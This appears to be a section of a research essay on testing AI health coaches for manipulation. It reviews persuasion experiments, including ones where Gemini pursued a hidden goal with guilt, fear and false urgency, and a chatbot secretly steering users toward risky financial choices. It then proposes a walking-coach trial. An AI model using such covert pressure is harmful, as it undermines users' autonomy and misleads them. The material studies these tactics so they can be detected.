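These results count against the idea that nudges work only when hidden, but they don't show that the nudges are harmless. Some people may not have read the sign, and others may have understood it and still been influenced. A father's guilt trip can also work when fully disclosed, and Klenk quotes the philosopher Allen Wood as finding open manipulation more appalling than hidden manipulation. Defaults and shop displays also differ from a conversation with a coach that has the user's history.

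A weaker effect is ambiguous too. Suppose a prompt adds 40 steps without an explanation of how it works and 10 with one. The other 30 steps may have depended on the user not knowing how the prompt worked, but the explanation may also have made the message tedious or made an innocent reminder sound sinister. Adding an equally long note about something neutral to the comparison message would help account for the tedium, but not for the suspicion.

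Informed endorsement measures whether a user approves of an influence after learning how it worked and whose goal it served. This is better than a satisfaction score because she knows what she is approving. It also suits users who asked for pressure, since two people can reasonably take different views of the same forceful coaching.

Evaluators should ask users about the coach's influence both immediately and some months later, because answers at either time can mislead. Immediately afterwards, a user may be pleased with her walk, reluctant to admit that a trick worked, or unable to foresee that the same message will annoy her by the fiftieth time. Months later she knows what living with the coach is like, but it may have changed what she wants. If she now loves her streak of daily walks, for example, she might sincerely endorse everything that produced it. Evaluators should also ask about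 the method separately from the result, since people who are happy to have lost weight may excuse methods they would otherwise object to.

Dropout can make later endorsement look better than it is. Suppose 100 people start, 60 remain after three months, and 48 of those 60 approve of the coach's methods. The company can report 80% approval. If it had also asked the 40 who left, the figure could have been anywhere from 48% to 88%.

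### Goals, refusals and withdrawal

Evaluators can have each user write down her goals before she sees the coach's first message, then check at the end whether she has made progress on them. The woman who wanted energy for her children would score badly if she still lacked it, even if her step count had doubled. The goals have to be recorded first so that the coach can't influence them. A coach that begins with a conversation about goals, as Bloom's does, may already be shaping them.

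A coach scores worse on this measure when users change their minds for good reasons, so evaluators should let users revise their goals but keep a record of the originals. The measure also works only if the original goal was good, which may not be true for an underweight user who wants to lose weight. And it can't detect harm caused by the coach's methods, because shaming users may be an efficient way to get them to their goals.

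How hard it is to refuse a coach is one measure of pressure. An evaluator can count the taps and seconds it takes to decline a prompt or cancel the service, and check whether the coach argues or acts hurt when someone tries. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for obstacles that someone deliberately creates to discourage a choice, such as requiring a phone call to cancel a subscription that took one tap to start. But measuring this difficulty misses anything that stops people from wanting to refuse. The companion apps' curiosity hook worked on users who had a prominent exit button, and a coach could offer an equally prominent one while lying about the user's health.

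A withdrawal period shows whether a change lasts. It can also hint at manipulation, though neither stopping nor continuing is conclusive. A user who stops walking as soon as the coaching ends may have been responding only to pressure. But people with poor memories may also stop taking their pills when an honest reminder disappears, and they were right to rely on it. Shame can keep someone exercising long after she has deleted the app. Asking people why they continued or stopped helps to separate these cases, though they may not know.

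### Questionnaires about autonomy

Self-determination theory is a psychological theory that change lasts longer when people feel it is their own choice. In its questionnaires, people report whether they act because they value the goal or because they feel pressured, and whether a doctor or app has offered them options and understood their point of view. Their answers show what being coached feels like, which step counts and message ratings don't measure.

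*Identifying the Most Autonomy-Supportive Message Frame in Digital Health Communication* (Smit, Zeidler and colleagues, 2019) used one of these questionnaires to test whether gentler wording or real options made an online programme feel more supportive. The researchers randomized 720 Dutch adults who wanted to eat plenty of vegetables and analysed 525, excluding people who didn't finish or gave implausible answers. Half the versions made suggestions, such as "you could try to bring snack vegetables to work", and half gave commands, such as "you must bring snack vegetables to work!" The versions also differed in whether people could choose which plans to make.

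The wording did not significantly affect how much people felt the programme supported their autonomy, how relevant they found it or how they graded it. Choice raised the overall grade by roughly 0.3 points out of 10 (p = 0.003). Its effect on perceived autonomy support was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Among people with a high need for autonomy, choice also made the advice seem more relevant.

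The better grades may have come from the advice rather than from choice, because people who chose their plans then got advice tailored to those plans, while the others got general advice. The session took about 16 minutes, and the team didn't measure what anyone ate afterwards. A command that seems brisk in one session might become unbearable after three months of daily prompts.

Some people respond to gentler wording. Smit and colleagues cite two studies of printed newsletters, one on cancer screening and one on eating fruit and vegetables, in which gentler wording changed behaviour more among people who preferred it. Others would rather have an expert tell them what to do. Asking users which style they want could therefore be a more reliable way for a coach to respect their autonomy than replacing every "must" with "could".

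The main weakness of these questionnaires is that they measure only how free people feel. One item in the study asked whether the programme had given participants choices and options. A coach could get a high score on it by asking "Would you like to walk at six or at seven?" every evening, without offering the option of staying at home.

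## What experiments with AI persuaders and AI coaches have found

Researchers have studied AI influence in two largely separate kinds of experiment. In persuasion experiments, thousands of people talk to an AI that tries to move them towards a position the researchers chose. These experiments are large enough to detect modest effects, but most test a single conversation that the participant didn't ask for. In coaching trials, people who want to exercise more use an AI coach for several weeks, but with only a few dozen participants, these trials have been too small to show much about the coach's effect on behaviour.

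### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation directly, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the experiment, the opinion was about a national policy, how to divide a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or which of two supplements to take for sleep, digestion or inflammation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then argued for one side in a chat of at least five exchanges.

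The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and randomly assigned it one of two sets of instructions. Under explicit steering, they told it to pursue the goal with particular manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, they specified no tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A third group of participants had no AI and read information cards that also favoured one side.

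Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to back it with money. They could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, invest an extra bonus in the mix of funds they had chosen, or give up bonus money for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements but didn't tell participants until the end, so people believed the money was at stake when they chose.

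In the table, the share who changed sides counts only people who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | AI, non-explicit steering | AI, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
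| Health: paid for the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

A second language model searched the policy chats for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet people changed their minds, signed petitions and donated at nearly the same rates in both groups, perhaps because the manipulative cues took the place of arguments that would have worked about as well. With about 500 people in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a true difference of several percentage points in how many changed sides.

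Users' ratings barely differed between the two versions either. On a five-point scale, they rated the policy chats 4.25 for helpfulness under non-explicit steering and 4.24 under explicit steering, and enjoyment ratings were similarly close. Ratings of how balanced the AI was fell only from 3.70 to 3.50. A company relying on satisfaction scores would have seen little sign that one version used guilt and fear far more often.

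### Where manipulative instructions did make a difference

Manipulative instructions sometimes matter. In finance, 49% of people who already leaned the AI's way became much more committed under explicit steering, compared with 42% under non-explicit steering and 17% with cards. In health, explicit steering changed the minds of 55% of those who began on the other side, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering.

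The health result matters most for coaches, but its cause is unclear. The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy chats, where they had checked the judging model's accuracy, so the number in the health chats is unknown. People also rated the explicitly steered health model as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, against 2.8) and more helpful. The instructions may have made its replies livelier, or its advantage may have come from being allowed to make things up, which the other version was told not to do.

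The AI had its weakest effects relative to the cards in health, and in one case it did worse than they did. This is partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. They changed 46% of minds, compared with 31% in policy and 35% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that the model's safety training made it stick closely to the facts it was given, and users did find it repetitive. In absolute terms, though, explicit steering changed more minds about supplements than about policy. Neither version of the AI got noticeably more people to pay for a supplement or consult a health adviser.

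The evidence linking particular cues to results is weaker. People changed their views less in chats where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more in chats where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Guilt might backfire, or the model may have used it when someone was already refusing to change their mind. The researchers didn't randomize individual cues, and they would have to assign guilt at random to learn whether it backfires. They also checked many pairs of cues and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

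The cue counts are rough. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but matched human raters on only 57% of examples chosen to be difficult. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, since the same model scored both versions, but either figure could be quite inaccurate.

In simulated conversations about policy, 1.9% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to help the person decide, compared with 22.3% when it was given a side to argue for but not told to manipulate. The model produced more of these cues with simulated users than it had with real people, so 22.3% is probably too high for real conversations. The result should still concern designers, because every persuasive coach has a side to argue for and may produce manipulative cues without being told to.

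The measure of success counts any movement in the AI's direction, whether it was good or bad for the person and whether the AI used sound reasons or tricks. A person the AI talked out of a reckless investment counts the same as a person it talked into one. The percentages in the table therefore show how persuasive the AI was, not how many people it harmed.

Outcomes in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. However, these comparisons pooled people who had talked to the AI with people who had read the cards, so they may only show that, for example, Indian participants were more willing to sign a petition regardless of how they were asked. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves in policy and health even though fewer of them became more convinced, which suggests that a change of opinion does not reliably predict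 behaviour.

### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about ten British policy questions. The researchers measured how far each persuader shifted people's agreement on a 100-point scale, relative to a conversation on a neutral topic.

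Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and stood to win up to £1,000. The AI models shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 8.2 points more than randomly recruited online workers did.

Teaching the debaters didn't close the gap. The team gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

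The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to roughly human length and speed (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). In normal use, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and began answering in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more.

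Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver. That is the most likely explanation, though the experiment changed length and speed together, and nobody randomized the number of claims. If they are right, the advantage probably doesn't carry over to a coach's prompts, because a 20-word notification has no room for dozens of facts. It could carry over to the conversation that opens when the user taps the notification.

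This finding complicates the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion. The AI was supplying reasons and evidence, as rational persuasion does. But inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when they were getting them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A user can't inspect and reject evidence that arrives faster than she can check it. None of the eight cues in Google DeepMind's list covers an ordinary factual error, so evaluators also need to check whether a coach's claims are true. Otherwise, a coach that overwhelmed users with false health claims in a friendly tone could pass that test.

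The last of the four experiments measured behaviour by having people talk to an AI or a professional fundraiser and then decide how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The money was real, but people made only one decision, minutes after the conversation. Someone who wants to start running has to make the same decision repeatedly, often when she is tired and not talking to the coach.

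### What is left weeks or months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants. Among the 2,782 who rated their policy views again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI had initially had a threefold lead over the human fundraisers in donations, but when the donors got a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

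It is unclear whether repeated conversations would have sustained the effect or weakened it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that AI's advantage over paid human persuaders shrank over repeated interactions. This could be the same fading seen with prompts, but the study tested models from 2024 and measured the gap between AI and humans, which can also shrink because the humans improve.

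In another 2025 study, the UK AI Security Institute's *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the hobby group's. Self-reports probably overstate how much people did, and some would have done it anyway. Even so, the result shows that users can take a coach's advice without benefiting from it, a distinction that a coaching company might be tempted to ignore.

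In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues had 981 adults use a chatbot daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices and to a type of conversation. People who chose to use it more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more. But emotional dependence bears directly on autonomy, and few coaching trials measure it. Usage statistics are not a substitute, because they would make a dependent user look like one of the coaching app's successes.

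### Coaching messages that users like better

Trials of AI coaches have so far been best at showing which messages people prefer. Song, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, ran a 30-day trial in which 93 people enrolled and 54 took an active part. On each of 28 days, participants filled in a survey of about five minutes about their mood, confidence and plans, and then received one motivational message. The researchers randomized how the software produced it:

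| Method | Who chose the type of message | Who wrote it | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | Fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Contextual bandit | Fixed template | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model with history | Language model, using the last 10 days | Language model | 3.89 |
| Combined | Contextual bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

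Because each person saw messages from all five methods, differences between people can't explain the gap of about one point between templates and the language model. Message length might explain it, since the templates were short and a longer message may feel more personal whatever it contains. The bandit showed no benefit over random choice once the analysis allowed for other influences on the ratings. Song and colleagues still favour the combined method, partly because its rule for choosing the type of message is explicit. An auditor could therefore see why the coach picked a warning over an encouragement, though not why it used particular words.

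Participants rated messages about the benefits of exercise 3.74 on average and messages about the costs of inactivity 2.93. The gap narrows to about half a point after adjustment, and the comparison isn't fully randomized because the software chose many of the message types. The ratings also don't show which type works, since people may dislike a warning and still go for a walk because of it. The messages aimed to increase steps, but the trial did not include step counts as an outcome and had no days without a message for comparison.

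The researchers gave people a questionnaire on their reasons for exercising, based on self-determination theory, at the start and at the end. They could match both sets of answers for only 28 people. These participants reported less guilt about missing exercise, which would be a good sign for autonomy, but they also agreed more that exercise is a waste of time. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions, and some participants took the second survey during the final exam period. Even a clear change would have been hard to attribute to any one method, since everyone had received a mixture of all five.

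Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, tested coaching messages tailored to personality. They asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week and rate messages that a coach might have sent them then. A language model wrote the messages, and for half of them it was given the person's scores on a personality test. This made no detectable difference to how people rated a given message. But people who happened to see a larger share of personality-matched messages gave higher ratings overall. The quarter who saw the largest share gave ratings roughly 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than the quarter who saw the smallest.

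The data give little support to the researchers' suggestion that matching may work through accumulated exposure, as rapport does between people. The share of matched messages ranged only from 40% to 57%, and it varied because the model sometimes withheld a message, not through randomization. The average participant saw about 26 messages, so participants in the highest and lowest quarters differed by only about three matched messages. If one matched message has no visible effect, three more are unlikely to improve a person's opinion of all the rest. An unmeasured difference between participants is a more likely cause. Participants also rated everything in retrospect, so the study did not test real repeated exposure or measure behaviour.

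### Empathy that users didn't notice

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, come closer to testing a method of influence over time. They built three versions of a WhatsApp coach for walking. One was instructed to avoid empathy, one showed whatever empathy the language model produced by default, and one looked for openings for empathy, such as a user criticizing herself, and answered as a health professional might. Participants talked to the coach every two days for six weeks and switched versions each week, in one of three orders.

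The analysis includes 13 of the 33 people who started. They reported an average of 4,741 steps a day with the unempathetic version of the coach, 5,217 with the default and 4,885 with the most empathetic, differences well within what chance could produce. Whichever version people were using, their daily steps rose by about 69 with each day in the study, or nearly 3,000 over the six weeks. Nobody can tell whether the coach caused this increase, because the study had no comparison group without a coach and the people who stayed were probably those who were doing well.

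The researchers put more weight on two trends. People's intention to follow the coach's advice, and their confidence that they could, changed more favourably over time with the most empathetic version than with the unempathetic one (p = 0.031 and 0.047). These effects would be modest, about half a point on a five-point scale over six weeks, and these are two results from many tests. Intention was otherwise declining, so empathy may only have slowed the decline. The researchers also note that fewer people dropped out after talking to the empathetic version. If 18 people left, the split was nine, six and three, which could easily happen by chance.

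Many of the nine people who gave exit interviews hadn't noticed that the coach's empathy changed from week to week. One said they didn't care about empathy in an exercise coach, and the 106 people who filled in the initial survey had tended to prefer a direct coach to an empathetic one. Li and colleagues argue that a warm tone can still sway people without their thinking about it, and recommend including empathy where motivation matters.

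If the effect is real, this recommendation raises the question of autonomy behind the hidden-influence account of manipulation, because the coach would be influencing people by a means they hadn't noticed and, in many cases, had said they didn't particularly want. That doesn't make it manipulation, since good human coaches are warm too and few clients would object on learning that the warmth had helped. But the trial could have measured whether its own participants endorsed the influence once they were told about it at the end.

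Other remarks from participants are more troubling. One participant felt pressure to exercise because the coach would ask about it again, though that person might well be grateful for the pressure. Another had been afraid to give the coach negative feedback in case it got angry, which shows that a humanlike coach can distort the ratings evaluators use to judge it and make users less free to say no.

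### What Bloom adds on behaviour

The trial of Bloom, the Stanford app with a language-model coach, remains the most useful of these because participants' watches recorded their activity. The coach led to much more app use but no visible additional exercise. Activity increased in both groups, and the novelty of owning a watch can't explain the increase, because Jörke and colleagues accepted only people who had already worn one for three months, and had their watch data from that period.

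Interviews suggest why the coach made so little difference to exercise. Participants in both groups said their weekly plans, the garden on the phone screen and the notifications kept them on track, and the version without a language model had all three. The conversations seemed to change how people thought about exercise, including what they were willing to count as exercise. The researchers expect such changes to help people stay active in the longer term. That is reasonable, but four weeks were too short to test it, and the team chose not to run significance tests on its many survey measures.

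Bloom also shows that a team can check a coach's methods before release. The researchers wrote hundreds of test messages, some of them harmful, and their filters caught at least 96% of the harmful ones. After the system rewrote the harmful messages, the same filters flagged about 1% or fewer. The share that was still harmful may be higher, since the same filters were used to check the rewrites. The researchers also raise attachment and overreliance as risks of giving the coach a personality. Filters that check one message at a time would miss both.

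All four coaching studies used versions of GPT-4. A current model might be better at getting people to walk and at influencing them in ways they don't notice, so these results don't show that it would respect their autonomy.

### Repeated exposure, real behaviour and autonomy together

None of these studies measures all three well:

| Study | Repeated exposure | Behaviour | Autonomy or manipulation |
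|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | One session | Small choices with money at stake | Manipulative cues, in policy chats only |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No repeated coaching, but a follow-up after months | Donations of up to £1 | Accuracy of claims |
| UK AI Security Institute | One conversation, with a follow-up after weeks | Self-reported | Not a main outcome |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Self-reported socializing | Emotional dependence |
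| Song and colleagues | 28 days | None | Guilt and other motives, with no comparison group |
| Hofer and colleagues | None in daily life | None | None |
| Li and colleagues | Six weeks | Self-reported steps | Interviews on whether people noticed the empathy |
| Jörke and colleagues | Four weeks | Activity recorded by watches | Message filters, and a survey on shared decisions |

Bloom comes closest, but it compared a whole conversational coach with no coach, so it can't show what any particular method of influence did. It was also too small to detect a modest effect on exercise. The year-long diabetes prevention trial provided much stronger evidence on health, but its main outcome was clinical, so it couldn't show whether the app's methods were fair.

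A tactic's effect may change with repetition, so the persuasion experiments and the coaching trials, even taken together, don't show what a manipulative coach would do over time. Guilt that adds nothing in one chat about policy could get someone who has told the coach about her goals to exercise for a week, and then lead her to switch it off. Or it could keep working for months while she comes to dislike exercise. An experiment with a single conversation can't distinguish these cases, and the coaching trials never randomized guilt. There is good evidence that AI can change opinions and small decisions within minutes, and weak evidence that people prefer messages a language model has written for them. There is almost no evidence on whether a coach that manipulates its users gets them to exercise more over several months than one that doesn't.

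## How to design a trial that tests an AI coach for manipulation

To test a coach for manipulation, researchers need to vary its methods at random for weeks, measure how much people walk, and find out what users think of those methods once they understand them. The design proposed below does this for a walking coach, using parts that researchers have already tested, mostly in separate studies. The trial of walking messages by Song and colleagues comes close, but it had no days without a message and didn't test whether messages still worked after people learned how they were meant to work.

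The proposed trial recruits 200 adults who want to walk more:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Users write down their goals, and a watch records their normal walking |
| Day 1 | The team randomly assigns each user to a disclosure group and to a version of the coach |
| Weeks 1–8 | Twice a day, the app randomly picks one of four options, including silence |
| Weeks 9–12 | Prompts and conversations stop, but the step counter stays |
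| End of week 12 | The team explains the methods and asks users whether they approve |
| Month 6 | A separate team asks about goals and approval again |

### Goals and messages

Users write their goals in a plain form before they use the coach, because a coach can change what people write. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), people who got guidance from a chatbot set more specific goals and made better plans than people who used a chatbot without guidance. The coach can offer this useful help on day 1, but the team should keep both the original and revised versions of each goal. Otherwise, a coach could score well by talking users into goals that it can easily help them meet.

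During the eight weeks, each user has two decision points a day. If she is available, the app picks one of four options, each with a probability of 25%:

| Option | Example message | Note for users in the disclosed group |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | None | None |
| Plain reminder | "You planned a walk for 12:30." | "This message repeats your own plan." |
| Reasons | "You said walking helps you sleep, and you're free until one." | "This message gives a reason because reasons get some people walking." |
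| Mild pressure | "You've walked four days in a row. Skip today and that ends." | "This message mentions your streak because people hate losing one." |

Researchers have already run trials with several options at each decision point. *Personalizing digital mental health* used seven options, including silence, and *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* assigned each of four exercises with 25% probability.

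If a user replies to a prompt, the coach keeps to the same method until the next decision point. Without this rule, the coach could start with reasons and switch to pressure, which would mix the two methods in the comparison. The main short-term outcome is steps in the next 30 minutes. The app also records every snooze, dismissal and disabled prompt.

### Who learns how the messages work

The team can't randomize the notes explaining the coach's tactics from one message to the next. A user who learns on Monday that the coach mentions streaks because people hate losing them will still know it on Tuesday, when the message has no note.

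*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. In its experiment, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot also received data on their heart rate and pupil size and was told to adapt to their apparent state. Participants learned about this halfway through the experiment. Before they knew, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Afterwards, the difference was 0.33 points.

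The technique seemed to lose its effect after disclosure, but boredom or practice could also explain the change. The disclosed conversations always came last, because people can't go back to not knowing, so the researchers don't attribute the change to disclosure. Their results also show why a trial shouldn't rely on ratings. People's opinions moved further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data, and there was no clear evidence that disclosure reduced this.

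The proposed trial avoids the order problem by randomizing disclosure between people. From day 1, 100 users see the notes in the table, while the other 100 see equally long notes about the app's settings. A team that wants to compare the same person before and after disclosure could instead randomize the week in which each user first sees the notes. Some would start in week 2 and others in week 6, so disclosure would not coincide with one stage of the trial. This design gives each person fewer weeks in each condition and requires more assumptions about how quickly prompts lose their effect.

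### What the coach is optimized for

The team also randomizes each user to a coach optimized for engagement or a coach optimized for her written goal. Because the team also picks the kind of message at random, such as reasons or pressure, optimization can affect only the wording and the conversation that follows. For each prompt, a language model writes five candidate messages of the assigned kind. The engagement coach favours the candidates most likely to get replies and longer conversations, and the goal coach favours those most likely to bring the user closer to her goal. Every candidate has at least a 10% chance of being sent, so that researchers can still compare them.

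Optimizing for engagement is realistic, and designers can have good reasons for it. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that LowSalt4Life 2 rewards its algorithm when people open the app within 30 minutes, because no sensor can tell whether they chose low-salt food. The researchers expect this proxy to work early in the trial but not in the final month, when people who have learned to avoid salt may no longer need the app. The algorithm would then count their success as a lack of response.

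A trial can also vary what the AI is tuned towards. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long study that did this by adjusting how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. The relationship-seeking versions made people about six percentage points sadder when conversations ended. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting, so a trial that tested only the two extremes could have underestimated the risk.

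Neither group in the walking trial learns what its coach was optimized for until the trial ends. If the notes also revealed this, users of the engagement version would learn something worse about their coach than the other group would, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of understanding a technique from the effect of distrusting the company.

### Withdrawal and approval

In weeks 9 to 12 the prompts stop, and the team pays everyone equally to keep wearing the watch. The team must wait until after week 12 to debrief participants, since learning about the pressure might change how much they walk.

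The team then offers each user a choice between another month of coaching and a small payment. Next, it shows her some of the messages she received, explains the technique behind each and tells her what her coach was optimized for. It then offers the same choice again, and asks separately whether she approves of each method and whether she is happy with the result.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used this kind of repeated choice with 2,012 people who had picked an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. Both promoted certain titles, usually without saying so. Roughly a third of people kept their book instead of taking $1. After the researchers revealed which books had been promoted, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group. Giving up money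 is a more convincing sign of approval than ticking a box, but the amount needs testing beforehand. In the study's pilot, nearly everyone took the cash when it was $2.

### The disclosure contrast

The most informative result is how much more disclosure weakens pressure than it weakens reasons. Suppose the trial finds these average gains in steps, compared with sending nothing:

| | Without disclosure | With disclosure | Loss |
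|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Reasons | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The contrast is 40 − 5 = 35 steps. This result would support the view that pressure worked largely because users didn't understand it or weren't thinking about how it worked, while giving reasons worked almost as well when the technique was disclosed.

People discount even honest arguments when they learn that someone is trying to persuade them, so researchers need to subtract the effect that reasoned arguments lose on disclosure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy using facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 when a label identified it as AI, and only 6.3 when people also saw its instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal. A test that treated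 any loss of effect as proof of manipulation would therefore classify this fact-based chatbot as manipulative.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect of disclosure with a manipulative chatbot that had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who wanted help with money towards risky decisions. Among 488 people, those who got no warning moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, while those who saw its tactics and hidden incentives labelled during the conversation moved 3.3 points.

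Together, the two experiments suggest that disclosure reduces the effect of manipulation more than the effect of facts. But one result shouldn't be subtracted from the other, because the experiments used different topics, models and disclosures, and the second chatbot also had a harmful goal to reveal. The walking trial compares pressure and reasons in the same people, with the same coach and the same kind of note.

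This also makes the contrast more precise than it first appears. The steps people take without a prompt cancel out, so comparing pressure directly with reasons in each group gives the same answer: (60 − 50) − (20 − 45) = 35. Each user's steps after pressure are compared with her own steps after reasons, so it doesn't matter if one group includes keener walkers. The no-prompt moments are still needed to show whether either kind of message works.

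### Why a large contrast isn't proof

A contrast of 35 steps doesn't prove manipulation, because the note may have made a harmless message less effective. The note's words "People hate losing one" make a cheerful remark about a streak sound calculating, and some users may refuse to walk to show that the message doesn't work on them.

The trial can partly test whether disclosure itself puts people off. In the disclosed group, the team can add a true general note, "This coach sometimes mentions streaks because people hate losing them", to a random half of the plain reminders, which contain no pressure. If people walk less after reminders with the note than after those without it, the note is discouraging them. But with about 1,120 reminders of each kind, this test would detect only a large effect.

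The contrast also depends on the size of the original effects. If disclosure cuts the effect of pressure from 60 steps to 30 and the effect of reasons from 10 to 5, both fall by half, but the contrast is 25 steps because pressure had the larger effect to begin with. Researchers should therefore report the percentage losses as well. In the main example, pressure loses 67% of its effect and reasons lose 10%, so the conclusion holds on either measure.

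A contrast near zero wouldn't show that the coach is free of manipulation. Guilt can work on someone who knows what is happening, and users may also fail to connect a note with the message beside it. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some titles and labelled those titles "Sponsored". People in that group chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% without the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with labels, people's average score for identifying the promoted books was only 35%. The walking trial should therefore ask users now and then what the latest note said.

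Disclosure may also lead people who dislike pressure to switch the coach off. Excluding them would shrink the measured difference between the arms, so the analysis should include everyone the trial randomized.

### What 17,920 randomizations can and can't show

With 200 users, 56 days, two decision points a day and 80% availability, the trial has

200 × 56 × 2 × 0.8 = 17,920 randomizations.

Each of the four options gets about 4,480 of them, half in each disclosure group. If half-hour step counts have a standard deviation of 400, the 95% interval for the effect of pressure compared with silence in one disclosure group would be about plus or minus 23 steps, so an effect of 60 steps would be easy to detect.

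The disclosure contrast is harder to measure because it combines four averages, each with its own error. Under the same assumption, its interval would be about plus or minus 33 steps. If the true contrast were 35 steps, the trial would have only a slightly better than even chance of finding a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 370 people, or more if users differ greatly in how they respond to pressure. A team limited to 200 people should lengthen the trial or treat it as a pilot for this question.

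The end-of-study comparisons still rest on 200 people, however many times the app randomizes their messages, because each user has only one final level of walking, one set of goals and one decision about whether to keep the coach. If the standard deviation of users' average daily steps is about 2,100, after adjusting for how much each person walked before the trial, comparing 100 users of the engagement version with 100 users of the goal version would give an interval of about plus or minus 580 steps a day. That margin is larger than the 489 steps a day added by the entire myBPmyLife package. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 500 steps, the trial would need about 280 people in each group.

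Approval is no easier to measure. If 60% of one group and 45% of the other endorse the coach's methods, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points. Researchers who want to know whether disclosure matters more for one version of the coach than the other have only 50 people in each of the four combinations of coach version and disclosure.

### How to read the results

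Most patterns the trial could produce have more than one explanation:

| Result | Best reading | Rival reading | What would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure weakens pressure much more than reasons | Pressure relied on users not understanding it | The note made a harmless message sound sinister | Whether the general note also weakens plain reminders |
| Disclosure weakens neither | Neither method relies on secrecy | Users ignored the notes, or pressure works in the open | Whether users can recall the notes and approve of the methods |
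| Engagement rises but goals stay flat | The coach holds attention without helping | Benefits take longer, or the trial was too small | The width of the interval, and progress by month 6 |
| Goals drift towards the operator's interest | The coach is changing users' wants to suit the company | Users have found something they enjoy | Whether goals drift as much with the goal version |
| Walking collapses after withdrawal | Users were responding to pressure | They relied on a useful reminder, or the weather changed | Whether the fall differs between versions and between seasons |
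| People walk more but reject the method after debriefing | The method worked against their own standards | The debriefing put it in a bad light | Whether they also give up the coach for money, and what they think months later |

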